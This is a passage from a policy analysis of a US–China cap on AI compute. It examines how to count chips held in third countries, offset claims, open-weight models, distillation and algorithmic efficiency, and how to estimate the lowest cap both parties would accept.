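| Rule | Whose chips they are | How a party could evade the rule | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia's | Build abroad | Import records and site visits |
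| Owner | The United States' | Sell the site to a foreign partner and rent it back | Ownership records |
| User | China's | Rent through a foreign subsidiary | The cloud company's customer records |

The choice of rule affects the floor as well as the caps. Suppose Malaysian companies own and use another 50,000 H100-equivalents, and a party insists on a margin of 4 to 1 over Malaysia. With the same chips in the same use, the floor is 600,000 under the territory rule, which counts 150,000 for Malaysia, and 200,000 under either of the other rules, which count 50,000.

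A rule based on territory is the easiest to check, since a large data centre is hard to hide. But a host government may know little about the chips in its country. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying advanced Nvidia chips there (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). He wanted the United States to name the buyers so that Malaysia could enforce American export controls.

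Companies from one country often own parts of the AI industry that are located in another. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. They link Swiss-based companies to nine positions but found only one on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. They warn that neither ownership nor location is enough to establish government control.

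In the Malaysian example, control of the chips is divided. The Chinese developer decides what they run, but it could quickly lose access to them. Malaysia could cut the power or seize the building, and the American company could lock the developer out remotely, either by its own choice or on Washington's orders. If Beijing fears a sudden break with Washington, it will not regard rented chips as equal to chips in Inner Mongolia.

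Counting compute by user comes closest to measuring who is building AI with the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the hardware they use. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, so an inventory by owner would show two of the world's leading AI developers with almost nothing. Epoch therefore keeps a separate estimate of the compute developers use, which covers research, training and inference (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

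The difference between owning compute and using it matters most for China. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain much of the gap between the 5% owned by Chinese companies and the 10% located in China. It also leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If a treaty ignored rental, China could easily stay under its cap by renting compute abroad, for as long as foreign cloud companies and American export rules allowed it.

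Inspectors applying a user rule would have to identify the user carefully. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. But if a Brazilian company runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, the user is Brazilian. The Chinese developer gains influence and perhaps fees, but it can't take over those chips to train its next model.

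One solution is to count a chip against a party if it meets any of the three tests. The 100,000 chips in Malaysia would then count against both the American and the Chinese caps. The two national totals could no longer be added together to measure the world's compute, but the rule would close the obvious loopholes, and only chips with no connection to either party would be left in the third-holder column. Beijing could reasonably object that chips an American company could switch off would use up as much of China's allowance as chips China controlled completely. Negotiators could meet that objection by giving rented chips less weight.

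### How much of the outside stock is American

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. This share covers a different set of chips from the 72% located in the United States. It includes the five companies' data centres abroad and excludes all other American owners, such as SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

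Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much American-owned compute is overseas. Suppose owners other than the big five have 10% of the world's compute in data centres on American soil. The five could then have at most 62% there, so the remaining 9% of world compute that they own must be abroad. Nearly all of it would be in third countries, making up about half of those countries' 18% share. If the other owners had only 5% on American soil, the big five would have 4% abroad.

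The two percentages come from different datasets and cover slightly different periods, so an error of a few points in either could change the result a lot. Still, American companies probably own a large part of the compute located in third countries. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, 3.6 million are outside the two countries, and under the first assumption American companies own 1.8 million of those. The other 1.8 million would include any compute that Chinese companies own abroad, so holders from third countries would own less than that.

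A US cap on all compute owned by American companies would therefore limit much of the compute in other countries. If the cap covered only compute on US territory, all of the compute in other countries would be uncapped, and American companies would have a reason to build more abroad.

### Plans for 2030

The stock of AI compute outside the two countries is small today, partly because most American allies have built so little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It found no major AI data centre known to be operating in South Korea, Italy or Australia.

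Governments and companies have announced much larger projects. The table converts some of them into H100-equivalents. The Decoder's figures for January 2026 imply that one gigawatt ran about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and each recent Nvidia chip counts as a little over two H100s.

| Place | Announced plan | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---:|
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced with the United States in May 2025 | 7.5 million |
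| European Union | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each | 1 million |
| France | Gigawatt-scale projects | 1.5 million per gigawatt |
| India | Google's gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, announced in October 2025 | 1.5 million |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips for the government and companies, announced in October 2025 | 600,000 |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of capacity finished in 2030 would hold more compute than the table suggests. But some of these projects will be late or smaller than planned, and some will never open. The table also counts compute by the country it is in. If it counted by owner, the site at Visakhapatnam would be American, as would whatever American companies end up owning in Abu Dhabi.

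How quickly a country can connect a data centre to power matters more than how much money it offers, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Using a financial model of data-centre projects, they estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. The United States and the UAE rank highest among the countries they compared, and Germany ranks last because projects there take longest.

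India would rise from fifth place to second in that ranking if it built a year faster, and the UAE would fall from the top two to fourth if war in the Middle East delayed it by eighteen months. The ranking measures how attractive each country is to investors and does not predict how many chips it will have, but these shifts show why a forecast for any one country in 2030 should have a wide range.

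The largest AI systems are also growing while third countries try to catch up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia, at best, to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if the trends it documents continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and need nine gigawatts. A one-gigawatt site would have about a ninth of the power that system needs.

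The most damaging mistake in an inventory is to treat announced projects as finished ones. Some rankings of national AI computing power credit the UAE with 23 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole world had at the start of 2026 and about six times what all third countries together had on the estimates above. The number makes sense only as a forecast for campuses that are mostly unbuilt. If it were entered as current stock in the floor formula, with a margin of 4, the floor would be 92 million H100-equivalents. No reduction could begin, because that is over six times what the United States had at the end of 2025.

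The same confusion can arise in careful work. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, operating or under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed compute. Three of the sites were in China. Taken literally, those figures imply a deployed total of about 44 million, more than twice the estimate for seven months earlier. New construction accounts for some of the increase. But the 12 million may also include unfinished sites, in which case it should not be divided by a total that covers only working sites.

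### A national total is not a cluster

A country's total chip count is also a poor guide to whether it could train a leading model. During training, thousands of chips exchange results constantly, and the links between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building.

Suppose a country has 500,000 H100-equivalents spread evenly over 50 sites. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, one site with 10,000 would take about 1,000 days to perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and all 50 working together perfectly would take about 20 days. Developers can split training between sites, so the real time would fall between those two figures, but the country would first need the engineering skill to do this and the legal power to commandeer chips from dozens of owners.

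China has a milder form of the same problem. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest, and Epoch estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Inference is much easier to spread out than training, since separate copies of a model can run on separate machines. An inventory should therefore list each outside holder's largest connected cluster, which better indicates whether it could overtake the parties by training a stronger model, and its total compute, which better indicates how many copies of an existing model it could run. Total compute matters more if the concern is a careless owner releasing large numbers of AI agents.

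### Whose side the outside compute is on

China may not regard third countries as neutral, as this inventory has so far. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union demanded 162 missiles to match those of Britain and France, and China could likewise demand compute to match what is in countries aligned with the United States.

A Chinese negotiator could cite American policy as evidence that the United States sees allied compute as a shared asset. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips and AI, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to go further and pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains, because they think not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk 2026) argues that the United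 States should export advanced compute, but not to China. Neither paper is government policy, but the negotiator could quote both to show that influential Americans see allied compute this way.

The next table uses estimates for the end of 2025 to show how large an offset China might ask for under equal caps. The middle column adds only the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in third countries that might not belong to American companies, because an owner rule would already count the rest under the American cap. The last column adds all 3.6 million, as a territory rule would allow. Both columns are upper limits because they assume that every third country sides with Washington.

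| Cap for each party | American side against China, owner rule | American side against China, territory rule |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 1.18 to 1 | 1.36 to 1 |
| 5 million | 1.36 to 1 | 1.72 to 1 |
| 2 million | 1.90 to 1 | 2.80 to 1 |

When each side had 6,000 warheads, British and French forces gave the West an advantage of only 7%, so Moscow could let the matter drop. Beijing would have a stronger argument over compute from the start. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, so it would not have to cut anything until an equal cap fell below that number. At that level, compute in third countries could nearly triple the American side's total.

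Beijing would also have good reasons to sign without an offset. The United States and all third countries together have about nine times as much compute as China. An equal cap of 2 million would reduce that ratio to 2.8 to 1, even if third countries kept all their chips. Soviet leaders twice dropped their demand for an offset when the rest of the deal was attractive enough, and this deal would be very attractive to China. Washington is much more likely to refuse, because it would have to give up more than six-sevenths of its stock.

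In the 1980s, Washington answered the offset claim by saying that it could not bargain over weapons it neither owned nor controlled. That answer would be less convincing for compute, because American companies may own half of the compute in third countries and the American government decides who may buy most of the chips. The answer still applies to a cluster that a French company owns and runs in France, but not to one that Microsoft owns.

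The United States could reply that compute abroad is worth less to it than compute at home, because the host government has some power over it and it may be easier to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals. These are fair reasons to count the chips at a discount, but not to leave them out of the count.

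The Gulf states are the hardest to classify. The UAE is not a democracy and has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it has joined an American-led technology coalition and is planning a very large data-centre campus with American help. It could still rent capacity to Chinese developers if it kept good relations with Beijing. A sensible inventory would list the owners and tenants of each Gulf site and recheck them often, instead of assigning the whole region to one side.

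Washington could make an offset claim too. *Marginalizing Europe* (Weber and Laha, 2026) describes China as building compute at home while exporting AI technology, especially to Southeast Asia. The amount of compute exported is probably small for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and China needs much of that itself. Washington's claim could be larger if it included capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, but then both governments could claim the same compute. Beijing could count the data centre in Malaysia as American because of its owner, while Washington counted it as Chinese because of its tenant.

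## Adjust for open-weight models, distillation and cheaper training

A chip count measures how much computing a third holder can do, but not how much it needs, because developers that follow the leaders can often reach a similar ability with far less. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took roughly eleven times as much, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability, GPT-5 scored 150 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.

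Followers can make up for a shortage of chips by starting from weights others have published, training on a stronger model's outputs, using better algorithms, or pooling chips from several sites.

### Published weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids having to train it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

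The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each open model's lag from the date a closed model first reached its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch's own index gave an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

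Open models probably do worse than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The lag in hacking ability is longer than the overall lag. Epoch put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it four to seven months behind. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's tests. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

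A six-month lag is little comfort to someone who fears a careless or hostile third holder. Epoch's researchers used a later version, GLM-5.3, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop such attacks.

A third holder that downloads an open-weight model does not get the data, experiments or staff behind it. It has to train to get a better model, and it still needs the chips to run a million copies.

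### Most leading publishers would be inside the agreement

A bilateral cap would bind Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba because they are Chinese companies. It would also bind Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model on 3 December, 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. These companies supply models to third holders but are not third holders themselves.

Developers outside the US and China, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sarvam in India, also publish weights, and the cap would not apply to them. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes Cohere and Sarvam in its survey of early 2026 releases. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as a model China's Ant Group released a few weeks earlier.

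A shortage of chips would not by itself limit Mistral to that scale. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) records that the company's cluster of 13,800 recent Nvidia chips in France had started operating by July. That is roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% efficiency. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less than that. Such a run would need the whole cluster, though, and AI companies typically spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

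*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would set a strict cap by banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Mistral's cluster could do that much computation in about a day, so the draft aims for global enforcement. Without it, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up with the United States and China in perhaps a couple of years.

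As Anthropic noted in July 2026 when it argued for safety tests before release, nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Models already released would therefore stay available whatever the two governments signed. A cap on chips or training runs would not stop new releases either. Moonshot could publish its best model the week before the treaty took effect and keep publishing models trained below the limit. To stop supplying models to other countries that hold compute, the parties would need a separate rule on publication.

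### Distillation

A developer that cannot download a model can still pay to use it and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute.

The evidence on distillation is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Epoch treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound in this case. A follower has to collect only a modest amount of text. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Chinese company MiniMax may have gathered 100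 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

Distilled models are less capable the smaller they are. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

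Distillation alone is also unlikely to make a model better than the one it learns from. Anthropic argues that the practice can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Anthropic has an interest in how people see distillation, because it sells models that others distil and wants the government to stop them. But its claim is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

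The leading laboratories could stop followers from distilling their strongest models by keeping those models in-house or offering them only to selected customers. They could not restrict access to an open-weight model in this way, because anyone who has the weights can generate as much training text as their chips allow. A French or Indian developer could still be distilling Kimi K3.1 Pro years after Moonshot stopped developing better models.

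### Cheaper training

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given ability, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a 10-fold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold.

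The highest of these estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development halted. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has so far needed to reach each level of ability. That amount falls about 60-fold a year when some levels are given more weight than others, while the median across levels is 16-fold. MIRI has a stake in the answer, but its method suits the case of a third country holding compute, because what matters there is how little compute a latecomer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached.

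One inefficient model can distort this kind of measurement. In December 2025, five months after xAI released Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of it on Epoch's index with about 120 times less training compute. But Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and its estimate of Grok 4's compute is also speculative.

The table applies these rates to a model that needs 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP today, or 100,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days. It shows what a developer would need to match that model two years from now, again in 100 days. At 10 times a year, for example, the requirement falls by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100.

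| Fall in compute per year | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after two years | H100-equivalents for 100 days |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 2 times | Epoch AI, low end | 8.8 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 9.7 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 50 times | Epoch AI, high end | 1.4 × 10^23 | 40 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted estimate | 9.7 × 10^22 | 28 |

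At the low estimate, only a large company or a government could match the model, though a university consortium might be able to at Epoch's best guess. With 28 or 40 chips, the developer could work in a rented office, and inspectors would have little chance of finding it. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which suggests how intrusive a treaty would have to be if the high estimates are right.

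The table holds ability fixed at today's level, which is appropriate if the fear is that someone will build a particular dangerous system, but not if it is that a third holder will overtake the parties. If everyone can train the same system with a tenth of the compute, a party with four times an outsider's compute still has four times the outsider's effective compute. The floor formula should include only savings that the outsider gets and the parties don't.

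Distillation reduces the compute needed to train a model, but multiplying that reduction by the full annual rate of algorithmic progress would count some of it twice. Epoch suspects that better data, including text generated by stronger models, accounts for much of the measured progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress, so nobody knows how large the overlap is.

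Some better algorithms save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a holder with few chips gains less from the same published idea than a holder with many.

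A follower also has to find out which ideas work. Epoch notes that MiniMax and its Chinese competitor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study the leaders' work. Copying can still be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

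### Pooling chips across sites

Pooling compute across sites usually raises the total a model needs, but it lets a holder train without one enormous data centre. The main obstacle is slow links between sites. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train alone for up to 500 steps, instead of one, before the sites combine their work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that this cuts traffic between sites by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of performance.

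The loss grows with the number of sites. Using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute, and Epoch extrapolates to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. On the same curve, 50 sites would need about 2.1 times as much compute as one. For the country with 500,000 H100-equivalents spread over 50 sites, training would take about 43 days, compared with 20 if the compute were perfectly pooled.

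*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large organisations have already trained several frontier models by combining data centres. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test of a newer version of DiLoCo, in which a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched the quality of single-site training. The sites used ordinary internet links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model was small by current standards, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

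Volunteers and small companies are much further behind. At the end of 2025, their largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. If a cap stopped frontier runs from growing, 20-fold annual growth would close the gap in a little over two years.

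That growth may not last, because pooling can use only the chips that people contribute. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is well short of today's frontier training runs, but 20 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

### Would a cap leak, or would followers slow down too?

Barnett, who also co-wrote that treaty draft, argues that compute limits become less effective as training gets cheaper, because a fixed threshold permits ever more capable models and eventually developers can train them on clusters too small to monitor. Governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict research as well. If someone published the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control the chips that could run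 it, which is much harder than controlling training. A model able to do AI research would be worse still, since it could find better algorithms without any large training run. Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, while most chips are still in a few large data centres.

The opposing argument is that followers move fast because somebody ahead of them keeps spending. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" with closed ones, which keep making new tasks possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, with modern language models and the first reasoning models. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that two changes whose benefits grow with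 scale could explain most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023. Such gains would slow if training runs stopped growing.

None of these papers is about a US–China cap, but the implication for one is fairly clear. Other countries with AI compute would keep the weights and research that were already public. They would get no stronger models to distil and fewer proven ideas to copy, and they would have to learn from their own experiments which ideas fail.

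I would not take this argument too far, because a bilateral cap would stop only American and Chinese training runs from growing. A French company that kept buying chips could still benefit from scale. Better data may also matter more than scale, and Epoch observed that AI had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. If the cap applied only to training runs, American and Chinese researchers could also keep finding and publishing better methods.

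The leak argument also has a weakness, because those rates of 6, 10 or 60 times a year may not hold under a cap. Researchers measured them while the leaders' training runs were growing about fivefold a year.

On present evidence, I think the leak argument is stronger for abilities AI already has, and the dependence argument is stronger for abilities it doesn't yet have. Another country can start from a model three months behind the frontier and could probably reproduce today's best models within a few years. To overtake the US and China, it would have to take the lead, which no follower has done since 2023.

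Better experiments could settle part of the dispute. The comparison of Transformers with LSTMs used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP, so its conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP are extrapolations. Epoch suggests repeating such tests at larger scales and studying how a shortage of compute affects researchers' progress. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips kept improving at close to the usual rate, without stronger models to learn from, a cap on compute would do little to slow AI progress.

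When a leading company withholds its best model, followers can't distil it, which allows another test of the dependence argument. If open-weight developers still matched that model within a few months, they would depend less on access to the frontier than the argument implies, although they might still benefit from knowing that the model was possible. The most useful case would be a developer outside both countries that trained a model without American or Chinese weights or outputs. The gap between that model and the frontier would show how much third holders can do with their own chips.

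## Estimate the lowest cap the parties would accept

The simple floor formula, F = m × T, assumes that a third holder can put every chip it has into one project and gets no more out of each chip than the parties do. Neither is likely. Most countries' chips belong to many owners, and a developer that copies the leaders can save compute. With a term for each of these, the formula becomes

floor = m × k × a × T

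As before, T is the third holder's compute and m is the margin. The new terms are k, the share of its compute that the holder can put into one project, and a, its efficiency multiplier, or how much further its compute goes than the parties' does. The formula is an illustration, not an established model, and is useful mainly for finding which assumption two negotiators disagree about.

### A worked example

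This section counts the world's AI compute as 100 points. On the shares estimated earlier, the United States has 72, China has 10 and all other countries together have 18. If the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, each point equals 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Suppose the largest single third holder has 4 points, or 800,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than South Korea has announced plans for, and about 27 times Mistral's cluster in France. With m = 1.5, k = 0.5 and a = 2,

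floor = 1.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 6

An equal cap of 10 points would therefore be acceptable to both parties on the day they signed. The United States would give up 86% of its compute, and China would give up nothing. If all third holders acted together, T would be 18 and the floor would be 27. China is already far below that floor.

The margin of 1.5 covers how much an outsider's compute could grow while a party responds. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a country outside the agreement that has just bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build the facilities. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site should take twelve. Finke recommends that a party give four months' notice before it withdraws, to give the signatories time to stay ahead.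 If the outsider's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, it grows about 1.5-fold in four months, so a party that can rebuild in four months needs a margin of 1.5. A party that needs a year would want a margin of 3.3, which raises the floor to 13.

The best evidence for k comes from American companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference. That is at most about a fifth of the compute in the United States. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's chips, because Google also rents chips to customers and uses others for products such as recommendation systems. So a k of 0.5 is reasonable for a company that owns its hardware or a government that has made AI a national priority, but high for a country in normal conditions.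 k could rise if distributed training makes small clusters useful for large runs, as Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

A value of 2 for a is cautious, because the evidence on distillation suggested several-fold savings. The value excludes gains from better algorithms that everyone can use.

Negotiators would also have to decide which chips count. The 20 million figure includes all chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of them were working by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The floor stays at 6 points in each case, but 6 points equals 720,000 H100-equivalents on the lowest count and 1.2 million on the highest.

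### Growth shortens the life of a cap

If the third holder's compute multiplies by g each year, so does the floor. A cap C that starts above the floor will stay there for

ln(C / floor) / ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a cap of 10 and a floor of 6, the top of the fraction is 0.51. At 3.3-fold growth the bottom is 1.19, so the floor passes the cap after 0.43 years, or about five months. At 1.2-fold growth this takes 2.8 years. The third holder has not caught up with the parties at that point, but it has used up their margin. At 3.3-fold growth it would draw level about four months later.

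The 3.3-fold rate (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1) comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that growth in quarterly additions had slowed from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

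Third countries' combined computing capacity is growing more slowly than the world's. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which adds 160 points on the index. If third countries got 12% of those points, as they seem to have done in the first half of 2026, their total rose from 18 points to 37, a 2.1-fold increase.

| Yearly growth | What the rate describes | Time until the floor passes a cap of 10 |
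|---:|---|---:|
| 3.3-fold | World chip sales since 2022 | 5 months |
| 2.5-fold | World chip sales since 2024 | 7 months |
| 2.1-fold | Third countries' stock, estimated | 8 months |
| 1.2-fold | Third countries' stock if the parties could slow it sharply | 2.8 years |

A higher cap would only delay this problem. At 3.3-fold growth, doubling the cap from 10 to 20 adds just seven months. Even if the United States froze its stock at 72 points instead of cutting it, the floor would reach that level in about two years.

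The cap could also speed up the growth of compute in third countries. American buyers took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, and under a cap they would stop buying. If manufacturers sold a quarter of those chips to third countries instead, those countries' stock would grow 3.8-fold in a year.

Growth in operations per second may also be the wrong measure if the concern is large numbers of AI agents. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips have improved more at running agents than in operations per second. At that rate, the floor would pass the cap in four months.

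*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show a related problem between the two parties. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI, but both keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After a year of honest compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries' AI systems would not have changed. With less time to respond, each country has to spend more on monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth the cost. In Gan's main example, that happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

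Those dates depend on invented values for what each government stands to gain, so they aren't forecasts. The mechanism is more persuasive. A stock cap would remove that mechanism between the United States and China, because neither could keep adding chips, but it would remain for any third holder that could still add them.

### Which assumption matters most

The formula is a product, so doubling any term doubles the floor. The most uncertain terms therefore add the most uncertainty to the floor. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

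| Term | Value in the example | Low value | Floor | High value | Floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Margin, m | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Share in one project, k | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.8 | 1 | 12 |
| Efficiency multiplier, a | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Third holder's compute, T | 4 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 18 | 27 |

The floor depends far more on which third holder the parties worry about than on anything else. It is about 0.2 points for a company the size of Mistral and 27 points for all third countries together. No proposed stock cap comes near the lower figure. More careful measurement can't settle which holder to use, because that depends on whether France, India and the UAE would ever pool their chips, and against whom.

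The growth rate has no effect on the floor at signing, but over a few years it affects the floor as much as anything in the table except T. After two years, the floor in the example would be 8.6 points if growth were 1.2-fold a year and 65 points if it were 3.3-fold.

The floor ranges from 0.02 points, with every term at its low value, to 432 points, with every term at its high value. The upper figure is more than four times all the compute in the world. A negotiator can therefore get almost any answer by choosing inputs, so a government that cites outsiders as its reason for refusing a cap should have to state the value it uses for each term.

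The example also favours low caps because it compares one of the third holder's projects with all the chips a party owns. If a party, like the third holder, could put only half its chips into one project, it would need twice as many, and the floor would rise to 12. An equal cap of 10 would then be too low from the start. Either government could probably concentrate its chips in an emergency, but the rest of its economy would have to do without them.

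Washington and Beijing would also choose different values for T. Beijing might count all 18 outside points as potentially hostile. If a cap based on ownership already covered compute owned by American companies, it might count only the roughly 9 points that those companies might not own. Even 9 points give a floor of 13.5. China has only 10, so a Chinese negotiator who used this argument would be asking for a cap that lets China build more.

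### Limits on the size of a training run

A similar calculation works for caps on training runs. At 40% efficiency, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a limit in FLOP can be converted into a number of chips.

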